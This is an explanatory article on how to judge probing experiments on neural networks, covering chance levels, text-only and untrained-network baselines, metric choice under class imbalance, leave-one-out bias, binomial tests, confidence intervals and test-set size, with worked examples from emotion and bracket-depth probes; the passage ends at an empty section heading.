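# Baselines and significance tests for probing experiments on neural networks

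## What a probe measures and why its accuracy needs a comparison

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains on the internal activations of a neural network to predict a chosen property of the input, such as part of speech or sentiment. The network's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, the property is decodable from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies of word vectors in 2015, after which it spread to translation systems, sentence encoders and image models. Probes now also serve as safety monitors that use a language model's activations to detect harmful requests.

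A probe's score is hard to interpret by itself. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of an experiment with a performance of 87.8 and points out that we can't call this high or low without comparing it to something. Different comparisons can lead to very different conclusions about the same probe.

### Layers and representations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding layer gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) that does not yet depend on context. Further layers then update these vectors in sequence. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which transforms each position separately. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, and the vector of activations for an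 input is the representation of that input at that layer.

Both parts of a layer add their output to the vector they receive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result, with normalisation left out, as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ the representation at layer $\ell$. The embedding is still a term of the sum at the deepest layer, so information about which words a text contains can survive all the way up. A property that a probe decodes at layer 11 may already have been decodable at layer 0.

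### How researchers train and score a probe

In *From Encoding to Generation* (October 2026), Bollepally, Yamauchi and West probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with an embedding layer and 28 layers above it, for ten emotions. They used 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each emotion. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled *angry*. They ran each description through the model, recorded the activations at all 29 levels, and averaged them over the tokens to get one vector of 3,072 numbers per text at each level. They then trained a separate probe for each level on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 800.

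Their probes were linear. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the representation, $W$ holds one weight for every pairing of a class with a number in $h$, $b$ holds one offset per class, and $g$ turns the resulting class scores into probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. With ten emotions and 3,072 numbers, that makes 30,730 adjustable values for 3,200 training texts. A probe with so much freedom could fit its training texts almost perfectly under nearly any labels, which is why accuracy on the training texts is worthless as evidence. Researchers restrain the weights with a penalty on their size, and they score the probe on held-out examples, which played no part in training.

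Testing a probe on randomly held-out examples is sometimes too lenient. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos held out a whole type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterpart, so the probe was always tested on a kind of prompt that was absent from its training data.

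An MLP probe is a small neural network with one or more nonlinear layers between the representation and the prediction. It can therefore recover properties that no weighted sum captures, such as whether exactly one of two activations is large. The gain is often modest. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that MLP probes beat linear ones by an average of 0.037 AUC on a medical question-answering task. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so an uninformative probe has an AUC of 0.5. The extra power also makes results harder to interpret, because a more expressive probe can compute more of the property itself.

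### The emotion probe and its baselines

Bollepally and colleagues' best probe used layer 11 and predicted the right emotion for 63.6% of the held-out texts. They also tested several simpler predictors on the same texts.

| Predictor | Held-out accuracy (%) | Lead of the layer-11 probe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 | 53.6 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 | 53.0 |
| Nearest average vector, same layer | 52.1 | 11.5 |
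| Linear probe on the embedding layer | 54.5 | 9.1 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6 | 9.0 |

The word-count classifier does not use the network. It is a linear classifier on TF-IDF scores, which represent each text with one number per vocabulary word. That number reflects how often the word occurs in the text, weighted down if most texts contain the word and up if few do. The layer-11 probe beats chance by 53.6 points, but it beats the word-count classifier by only 9, or about 72 of the 800 test texts. Only the 9-point lead is relevant to a claim that the network has computed something about emotion beyond the vocabulary.

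The 9 points are an average, and the difference varies between pairs of emotions. For a single pair, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a linear probe on the activations separated *furious* from *grateful* with 98.0% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for word counts. For *afraid* and *terrified*, the probe reached 60.3% and word counts reached 61.4%, so the activations gave a linear probe no advantage over word counts on this pair.

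### Rival explanations of a high score

Class imbalance is the simplest reason a probe can score high without using any information from its input. If 90% of the test sentences are in the past tense, a predictor that always answers "past" scores 90%. Calculating the chance level from the class frequencies accounts for this. The emotion data have equal classes, so the chance level there is 10%.

A probe can score well on a small test set by luck. Someone answering ten yes/no questions by coin flip will get seven or more right about 17% of the time. A binomial test or a permutation test gives the probability of scoring that well by chance on a given test set. With 800 test texts, a lead of 53.6 points is too large to be luck.

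The probe may also learn the task by itself. If the same words occur in training and test data, a probe can memorise the label for each word, using any vectors that identify the words. Researchers check for this by replacing the activations with random vectors, or by using a control task that assigns each word a random but consistent label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The shuffled-label score of 10.6% in the emotion study does not show whether the probe memorised words. Shuffling removes any relationship between training labels and test labels, so even a probe with unlimited memory would score near 10%. Shuffling can instead detect a fault in the procedure, such as test labels leaking into training.

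Information in the input words explained most of the emotion probe's lead. A text-only classifier, a probe on the embedding layer, and an untrained network of the same architecture can all test for this explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, object to guessing baselines because such baselines don't separate the structure a model computes from the structure already present in its input. How much the words explain also depends on the test set. On the prompts with matched alarming words, the probes that Tsatsos trained beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged as unsafe 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful.

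Finally, if a researcher probes every layer and reports only the best one, that layer may have scored well partly by chance. The medical study shuffled its labels, so that there was nothing to find, and retrained its probes for four models and four styles of writing. The average AUC over all layers was 0.488, about what guessing gives, but the best layers averaged about 0.56, and one reached 0.622. The best layer under real labels should therefore be compared with the best layer under shuffled labels. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, which is still clearly higher.

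Another safeguard is to choose the layer without looking at the test set. Bollepally and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation on the training texts, training on four parts and scoring on the fifth in rotation. Layer 11 scored highest, at 65.6%, then scored 63.6% in its single run on the held-out texts. Such a drop is normal when the best of 29 levels is tested on new data, though a two-point difference on 800 texts could also be noise.

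### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher probes a twelve-layer network for a yes/no property, using 200 test sentences, half labeled "yes" and half "no".

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network (%) | 54 | 56 | 55 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 62 | 66 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 68 |
| Untrained copy (%) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

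The best layer, layer 10, has 142 sentences right, compared with 124 for the untrained copy and an average of 100 for guessing. Each sentence is worth half a percentage point, so layer 10 is 21 points above chance and 9 above the untrained copy. Layer 5 is above chance but below the untrained copy. The scores also rise with depth, with a few small reversals, which might be taken as evidence that the network builds the property up gradually. A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau can measure that trend.

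### Null hypotheses and p-values

A statistical test turns a rival explanation into a null hypothesis, a precise account of how the data would arise if the claimed effect were absent. For layer 10, the null hypothesis could be that each of the probe's answers is right with probability one half, independently of the others. The null distribution is the distribution of scores expected under that hypothesis, which here is a hump centred on 100 correct answers out of 200. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed, which here means 142 or more correct answers.

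Stark (2016), in *The Value of p-Values*, describes the logic of p-values as ruling out explanations. If the p-value is small, either the explanation is wrong or it is right and something unlikely happened. A large p-value means that the explanation accounts for the data adequately, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. A p-value also isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is.

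Stark insists that the null hypothesis is the complete set of assumptions behind the calculation. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) introduces the American Statistical Association's statement, which treats the "underlying assumptions" as separate from the null hypothesis. Stark's definition is safer for probing. If the 200 sentences came from only ten documents, their outcomes would not be independent, and the p-value could be small for that reason even if the property were not decodable at all.

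Stark also warns against "straw man" nulls, explanations so unrealistic that rejecting them is no surprise. In probing, chance is often a straw man. Few people doubt that a text's words carry some information about its emotion, so rejecting guessing rules out very little. A harder test is to compare the same 71% at layer 10 with a null distribution from untrained copies, which score around 62%.

A small p-value does not imply a large effect either. According to the Association's statement, even a tiny effect can produce one if the sample is large enough. A guesser would be extremely unlikely to reach 51% accuracy on 100,000 independent, balanced test sentences, but that accuracy would be of little practical interest. The size of the lead over a relevant baseline therefore belongs next to the p-value.

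### Decodable and used

A probe that passes all of these comparisons still shows only that the information is present. Belinkov explains that this is because the researcher trains the probe after the network, and the network's own predictions never pass through the probe. Later layers may not use the information the probe finds. Bollepally and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their emotion result.

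Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested the gap between what probes can decode and what a network uses, in small networks that predict closing brackets. To choose the right bracket, a network must find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could also decode nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Erasing the directions that carried depth did not reduce the networks' accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. However, decodability and use were not fully separate, because further interventions showed that the depth and distance directions do help to steer attention. The networks also had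 only two layers.

In a study of word learning, *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a probe decoded which shape went with each noun from training at 99.2% accuracy, against 11.5% under shuffled labels, yet the models stayed at chance when they had to extend the pattern to new nouns. This is weaker evidence of unused information, since the probe and the failed task concern different nouns. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing a similar gap in human vision, where an object's category was decodable across much of the visual system but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

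Whether it matters that the network uses the information a probe finds depends on the probe's purpose. Barez and colleagues note that a monitor that only has to detect something just needs the information to be present. To support a claim about how the network reaches its answers, researchers need to remove or change the information and see whether behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the result is still ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route.

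## Chance level: the score a classifier gets without information

The chance level is the expected score of a predictor that has no information about the individual input. Such a predictor can still use the class frequencies in different ways, so "chance" can refer to several different numbers. These were all 10% for the ten equally common emotion classes, but they can differ widely when some classes are more common than others.

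### Three ways of guessing

Suppose that a test set has $K$ classes and that class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of it.

- Uniform guessing picks every class equally often and is right $1/K$ of the time, whatever the shares.
- Majority guessing always names the most common class, so it is right at the majority-class rate, $\max_k p_k$.
- Proportional guessing names each class as often as it occurs. A guess matches an item of class $k$ with probability $p_k$, so the expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares, $\sum_k p_k^2$.

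The proportional rate is at least $1/K$ and at most the majority rate. All three rates are expected values, and *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* warns that the score from guessing can differ greatly from them on a small test set, a problem the binomial test addresses.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, 784 factual questions. The model gave 235 correct answers, 402 wrong ones and 147 refusals. A classifier guessing among these three outcomes would have an expected accuracy of 33.3% if it chose each with equal probability, 38.8% if it chose each in proportion to its frequency, and 51.3% if it always chose "wrong".

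Each of Kazei's two-way probes had its own majority rate: 70.0% for telling correct answers from all others, 73.2% for telling refusals from wrong answers, and 52.7% for predicting correctness on questions about the period before the model's training data ended. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be 17 points above the majority rate on the last task and 3 points below it on the refusal task, even with the same network and the same set of questions.

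### Which guess a trained probe falls back on

If the representations carry no information about the property, a linear probe does best by setting its weights near zero and letting its offsets reproduce the class frequencies. When 90% of the inputs are negative, it gives every input a 0.9 probability of being negative, so it always answers "negative" and scores 0.90. *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) points out that no learning algorithm can do better than predicting the majority class when the labels are random. The majority rate is therefore usually the right chance level for accuracy.

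A probe that overfits may not reach even that. It picks up accidental patterns in the training data and answers "positive" for some share $q$ of the test inputs, with no relation to the truth. If the true share of positives is $p$, its expected accuracy is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

which for $p = 0.1$ is $0.9 - 0.8q$. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. On meaningless vectors it answers "positive" about 10% of the time, which is proportional guessing, and scores 0.82. Some researchers weight the rare class more heavily in training so that both classes count equally. An uninformative probe trained that way can answer "positive" about half the time, and its accuracy drops to around 0.50.

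A probe can score at the majority rate even when the representations contain the relevant information. Suppose 10% of examples are positive, and a probe gives every positive a probability of 0.3 and every negative 0.05. It separates the classes perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labels every example negative, so its accuracy is 0.90. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes language models for whether they are about to intervene in a conversation, uses AUROC as its main measure for this reason.

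### One test set, many metrics

The table below shows scores on the common metrics for yes/no answers, using a test set of 100 positive and 900 negative items. The first four rows show guesses that ignore the input. The last row shows an example from *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025), a detector that finds 50 of the 100 positives and raises 50 false alarms.

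| Predictor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Proportional guessing | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Always "positive" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Detector | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Balanced accuracy distinguishes the detector from a predictor that always answers "negative", which plain accuracy does not. It is the average of the accuracies within each class. The always-negative predictor scores 1 on the negatives and 0 on the positives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50. With $K$ classes, any guess that ignores the input has an expected balanced accuracy of $1/K$.

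Overall and balanced accuracy can differ greatly in real probing data. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) probed for the number of open brackets at each point in Python code, where shallow nesting is far more common than deep nesting. The two measures differed by up to 0.55.

F1 combines precision, the share of "positive" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true positives that the classifier finds:

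$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When 10% of examples are positive, always answering "positive" gives a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so the F1 is 0.18. No guess that ignores the input has a higher expected F1. If a fraction $p$ of examples is positive, the F1 of this constant answer is $2p/(1+p)$. With balanced classes this is 0.67, so a classifier with an F1 of 0.65 does worse than always answering "positive".

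*MoVa* (2025), on classifying moral values in text, instead uses proportional guessing as its random baseline. It shows that precision, recall and F1 then all equal the share of positives, which is 0.19 in its data. That baseline is lenient, since always answering "positive" would give an F1 of 0.32.

Macro-F1 calculates F1 with each class in turn as the positive one and averages the results. Proportional guessing scores highest here, slightly ahead of majority guessing. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes before calculating a single score. When every item has exactly one label and the pool includes every class, micro-F1 is identical to accuracy, so its chance level is again 0.90. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes micro-F1 as emphasising rare classes, but it does not do so in this case.

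### Metrics for rankings and for numbers

AUROC, called AUC in the previous section, depends on how the probe's scores rank positives against negatives, not on its yes/no answers. A tied positive-negative pair counts as half a correctly ranked pair, so a probe that gives every example the same score has an AUROC of 0.50 at any class balance.

This makes AUROC convenient, but it also means that different kinds of guessing get about the same score. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) used one baseline that made random predictions, ignoring class frequencies, and another that trained a probe on random vectors, so the probe could learn those frequencies. Across ten linguistic tasks, with 50 runs each, both averaged between 0.498 and 0.501 AUROC.

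Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each positive item when the items are ranked from highest score to lowest. In a random order, about one item in ten is positive at any depth, so average precision is about 0.10 in this example. A value of 0.40 would be four times chance here, but below chance on balanced data, where chance is about 0.50.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) checked these values with 100 runs of random predictions at each class ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. AUROC stayed centred on 0.5, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, rose roughly in line with the share of positives.

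A regression probe predicts a number, such as the length of a sentence, and researchers usually score it with $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value for test item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values in the test set. Predicting $\bar{y}$ for every item gives an $R^2$ of exactly zero. But a probe is fitted without the test set, so an uninformative one predicts the training average instead. That average usually differs slightly from $\bar{y}$, which makes the probe's $R^2$ slightly negative.

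Overfitting makes $R^2$ much lower, because random variation in the predictions adds to the error. If the predictions have the same average and spread as the true values but no relation to them, the squared error is twice that of always predicting the mean, and $R^2$ is about −1. Some papers use the same symbol for the squared correlation between predictions and true values, which can't fall below zero even when the two are negatively correlated.

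### Conditional baselines

All of these chance levels assume that the predictor knows nothing about the individual input. Often it could know something trivial, such as the word or its position, that already narrows down the answer. A conditional baseline gives the best guess for each value $x$ of the trivial variable:

$$c = \sum_x P(x)\,\max_k P(k \mid x)$$

A conditional baseline for part-of-speech tags could guess each word's most frequent tag. Its accuracy can't be lower than the majority rate when both use the true frequencies. Researchers should choose the guesses using the training data and score them on the test data, because a conditioning variable with many rare values would otherwise let the baseline memorise test labels.

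Kazei's questions fall into three categories. The model answered 62.2% of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about events after its training data ended. Guessing "correct" for every well-known question and "not correct" for the rest is right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for always guessing "not correct".

Kazei fitted baselines to the wording of the questions and to other simple features, including these categories. The best correctness probe beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 points over all questions, and scored 2.5 points below it within the obscure category. The probe for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers had a larger lead of 7.4 points. Kazei also probed for whether a question concerned events after the cutoff. The category determines that label, so Kazei excluded a baseline that used it, which would have scored 100%.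 Choosing a conditional baseline thus requires judging which information is too trivial to count.

Jiang measured how much position alone reveals in three artificial tasks, training small networks of several architectures on each.

| Task | Label at each position | Uniform chance | Position-conditional baseline | Range of shuffled-control means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of ones so far is odd or even | .5000 | .5000 | .4980–.5020 |
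| Dyck | Depth of bracket nesting, 0 to 10 | .0909 | .2423 | .2415–.2432 |
| $S_3$ | Current arrangement of three objects after a series of moves | .1667 | .1771 | .1747–.1788 |

In a random string of bits, odd and even parity are equally likely at every position, so knowing the position does not help with Parity. It helps a lot with Dyck, because each bracket changes the depth by one. The depth is therefore always even after an even number of brackets, and it has to stay low near both ends of the sequence. In $S_3$ there are two moves, so only two of the six arrangements are possible after the first move. This advantage soon fades, and the accuracy averaged over all positions is barely above one sixth.

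Jiang confirmed these baselines with shuffled controls, giving each input the entire label sequence of another input and training a new probe on the result. This removes the connection between an input and its labels but keeps each label equally common at each position. The control probes scored almost exactly the position-conditional baseline at every layer, while the real probes reached 1.000 on Dyck. Shuffling individual labels across positions would also have removed the positional information from the controls, so the gap between the real and control probes would have included accuracy due to position alone.

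The choice of baseline also affects scores that are meant to be comparable across tasks. Jiang rescaled accuracy as $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the probe's accuracy and $c$ is chance, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Jiang used uniform chance for $c$, so a probe that knew only the position would score 0.17 on Dyck instead of 0. This matters little for Jiang's Dyck results, where the lowest average would fall from 0.73 to about 0.68 with the conditional baseline, but it would matter more for a weak probe.

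A researcher can also build a test set on which the trivial predictor fails. In a follow-up, Jiang probed for the type of the innermost open bracket. The current token and the position each gave about 0.50 accuracy, but counts of the preceding tokens gave 0.75. Jiang therefore matched the test items on those counts and on the last four tokens, which brought these baselines to 0.500. Probes on the third of four layers still averaged 0.961 accuracy in transformers trained to predict the bracket type, but averaged only 0.543 in those trained to predict just the depth.

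AUROC needs conditional baselines as well. The test data in *Why2Speak* mixed conversations that called for an intervention with ordinary ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of conversation. Within a single type, a probe applied before the model's reasoning predicted the decision barely better than the text alone did, while a probe applied after the reasoning still predicted it almost perfectly.

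### Scores below chance

The way a researcher splits the data can also make an uninformative classifier score systematically below chance. In leave-one-out testing, the researcher trains on all items but one, tests on that item, and repeats this for every item. Kohavi applied this to a classifier that always guesses the most common class in its training data, using 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. Removing a flower leaves 49 of its own species and 50 of each of the others, so the classifier always guesses a wrong species. Its accuracy is 0% instead of the expected 33.3%. Every test gives the same result, so the estimate also looks perfectly stable.

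Random splits have a milder form of the same problem, because a class overrepresented in the training set is underrepresented in the test set. Kohavi repeatedly trained the majority guesser on a random two thirds of the flowers and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy averaged 27.68%.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, proved that the effect is general. If $N$ labels have the average $\mu$, removing label $y_j$ leaves a training average of

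$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{\mu N - y_j}{N-1}$$

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the held-out label and the average training label are perfectly negatively correlated. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the share of positives in training is 49/99 when the held-out item is positive and 50/99 when it is negative. A probe that outputs this share gives every positive a lower score than every negative, so pooling the scores from all 100 runs gives an AUROC of 0.

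Leave-one-out cross-validation pushes the scores of penalised linear probes especially far below chance, because the penalty pulls their outputs towards the training average. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23, compared with 0.48 for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The strongest penalties gave an AUROC of 0 and the weakest about 0.48, so choosing the penalty by leave-one-out tends to select one that is too weak. The effect on regression is smaller, with Austin and colleagues reporting a median $R^2$ of −0.016 on random data in their 2024 preprint.

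The bias disappears if every training set has the same class balance. Folds with exactly equal class proportions achieve this, but they aren't always possible. For example, a fold of five items can have 20% positives but not 10%. Austin and colleagues propose removing one random training item of the opposite class for each held-out item, which restored an average AUROC of 0.5 on random data. On 49 real datasets, cut down to 50 items each, the correction raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published biomedical analyses, it raised AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021. The bias is therefore mainly a concern for small datasets with weak signals, where it can hide a decodable property.

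Below-chance scores can have other causes. *Shared neural codes of recognition memory* found sustained below-chance accuracy when classifiers trained on one set of brain recordings were tested on another. The study treats this reversal as a meaningful effect, although its cause is unknown. A probe tested on a new dataset could also score below chance if the direction that separates the classes has flipped, in which case the representations do carry information about the classes.

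### What to report

A paper should give class counts separately for the training and test sets, since one overall percentage can hide a difference between them. The test counts should show which classes occur. In Jiang's Python data, only 7 of the 16 possible label values occur, so uniform guessing among those 7 has a chance level of 1/7 rather than 1/16. Small classes can make a metric unusable. *Intention Collapse* (2026) gives no confidence intervals for some AUROC values because resampling sometimes left only one class.

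A probing paper should also include a baseline in the same metric as the probe. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), on a protein language model, predicts the most frequent label in each training set for every test item and reports the resulting accuracy and macro-F1. A paper that reports F1 needs to name the positive class and the type of averaging, and its baseline should be the best constant or random guess for that version of F1. A paper on a regression probe should include the formula for $R^2$.

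Readers also need to know whether the researchers weighted the classes in training, how they formed the folds, and whether they pooled predictions across folds to compute the score. For a conditional baseline, the paper should name the variables the baseline uses and explain why they count as trivial. If the researchers publish the input, label, prediction and score for each test item, readers can calculate baselines the researchers did not consider.

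## The binomial test for accuracy on a held-out test set

A binomial test gives the probability that a guesser would do at least as well as the probe on a test set of the same size. Its inputs are the number of test items $n$, the number $k$ that the probe got right, and the chance level $p_0$ that the researcher chose for the task.

### From guesses to a p-value

The null hypothesis is that each answer is right with probability $p_0$, independently of the others. Any particular sequence of $i$ right and $n-i$ wrong answers then has probability $p_0^i(1-p_0)^{n-i}$, and there are $\binom{n}{i}$ such sequences. The p-value adds up the probabilities of $k$ or more right answers:

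$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_0^{\,i}\,(1-p_0)^{n-i}$$

Guessing ten binary labels by coin flip gives 1,024 equally likely sequences of guesses. Seven or more guesses are right in 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of them, or about 17%.

In the invented example of 200 balanced sentences, a guesser gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.1$. The probability of getting 113 or more right is 0.038, and of 112 or more, 0.052. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires at least 113 correct answers, or 56.5%. Because the count must be a whole number, the actual false-positive rate at that cut-off is 3.8% rather than 5%.

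Layer 4 classifies 116 examples correctly, which gives a p-value of about 0.014. Layer 10 classifies 142 correctly, for a p-value of about one in a billion. Layers 1 to 3 all score above 50%, but none is significantly above it at the 5% level. These p-values are calculated as if each layer were the only one tested, so they need to be corrected for testing twelve layers.

The test is one-sided because only a high score supports the claim that a property is decodable, so it will miss a classifier that is reliably wrong. In *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on electrical brain recordings (EEG) from 40 people and tested them on 51 others. Their classifier for painful and neutral scenes was right only 28% of the time on the new people. The upper-tail p-value for that score is close to 1, even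 though guessing would almost never score so low over thousands of trials.

### The threshold formula from brain decoding

Brain decoding trains classifiers on brain recordings much as probing trains them on activations, but usually with far fewer examples. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated 100 sets of random numbers, divided each into arbitrary classes, and ran ordinary classifiers with cross-validation. With fewer than 100 samples, two-class accuracies could reach 70% by chance.

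They recommended a threshold based on the binomial distribution, which many later studies have used:

$$\text{threshold (\%)} = \text{binoinv}\!\left(1-\alpha,\; n,\; \tfrac{1}{c}\right) \times \frac{100}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level and $c$ is the number of classes. The MATLAB function binoinv returns the smallest count whose cumulative probability is at least $1-\alpha$. For 200 items and two classes, a guesser gets at most 111 right with probability 0.948 and at most 112 right with probability 0.962, so the function returns 112.

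A probe has to exceed this threshold because the p-value includes the probability of the observed count itself. A probe with exactly 112 right has a p-value of 0.052. The difference between meeting and exceeding the threshold matters more on small test sets, as the two-class thresholds for the 5% level show.

| Test items | Threshold from the formula | Probability that a guesser reaches it | Lowest significant score |
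|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 (70.0%) | 0.058 | 15 (75.0%) |
| 40 | 25 (62.5%) | 0.077 | 26 (65.0%) |
| 100 | 58 (58.0%) | 0.067 | 59 (59.0%) |
| 200 | 112 (56.0%) | 0.052 | 113 (56.5%) |
| 500 | 268 (53.6%) | 0.059 | 269 (53.8%) |

It is easy to mistake a score equal to the threshold for a significant one, because Combrisson and Jerbi's look-up table describes its entries as the minimal rates for significance. Mari and colleagues correctly require an accuracy above 56% for 200 trials. *See, Hear, or Feel*, a study of a four-choice brain–computer interface, counted 8 correct trials out of 18 as significant, but at a chance level of 25%, the p-value for that score is 0.057. By the same rule, 3 correct out of 6 would count as significant, although a guesser gets at least 3 correct 17% of the time. In the invented example, layer 2's accuracy equals the formula's 5% threshold and layer 4's equals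 its 1% threshold of 58%, and neither is significant at the corresponding level.

Combrisson and Jerbi also misstate a threshold in their text. They give 70% for 40 items at the 0.1% level, but their formula and table give 75%. A score of 28 out of 40 has a p-value of about 0.008, which is eight times the 0.001 level. Calculating the p-value directly avoids these problems.

Another error is to treat the threshold as a new chance level. A threshold describes how high a single score could go by luck, but an average of many scores varies much less. Mari and colleagues compared the average accuracy of their 51 new participants with the average individual threshold. For painful versus neutral faces, the average accuracy was 54.7% and the average threshold was about 57.4%, so they concluded that the classifier could not beat chance. But 16 of the 51 participants exceeded their own thresholds, when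 only two or three would be expected to by luck, and the average accuracy was almost seven standard errors above 50%. The classifier probably did beat chance, though its accuracy was low. A researcher would make the same error by comparing the average accuracy of 50 probes with the threshold for one.

### Intervals around an accuracy

A p-value compares the probe with a single value of $p_0$. A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are compatible with the score. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that a two-sided test, using the normal approximation to the binomial, would fail to reject:

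$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For layer 4, with $\hat p = 0.58$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from 51.1% to 64.6%. The data rule out guessing, but they leave open whether the probe is barely better than chance or fairly good.

The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives almost the same answer here but fails when the accuracy is close to 100%. For 49 correct out of 50, it runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which is impossible for an accuracy, while the Wilson interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%.

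### How many test items are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. If a probe's true accuracy is 55%, it will get 113 or more of 200 sentences right only about 36% of the time. A non-significant result on a test set of this size is therefore weak evidence that a property is not decodable.

The usual normal approximation gives the required number of items as

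$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_1$ is the true accuracy. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, $z_\alpha = 1.645$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$. Because the lead over chance is squared in the denominator, halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of items.

| True accuracy, against 50% chance | Test items for 80% power |
|---|---|
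| 60% | about 153 |
| 55% | about 616 |
| 52% | about 3,860 |
| 51% | about 15,450 |

Accuracy is also a fairly coarse statistic, since it counts a confident right answer and a barely right one the same. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) argue in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* that testing a classifier's accuracy can have less power to detect a difference between two populations than a test designed for that purpose. A researcher who only wants to know whether two sets of activations differ may therefore not need a probe.

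Probing studies that count tokens often have the opposite problem. With 50,000 independent, balanced tokens, an accuracy of 50.5% has a p-value of about 0.013, almost the same as layer 4 in the invented example, but its 95% interval runs only from 50.1% to 50.9%. With a test set this large, a slight difference in class balance or word frequency is enough to make a probe's accuracy significant. A researcher can guard against this by setting $p_0$ to the lowest accuracy of interest, or by checking whether the whole interval lies above that accuracy.

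### Comparing two probes on the same items

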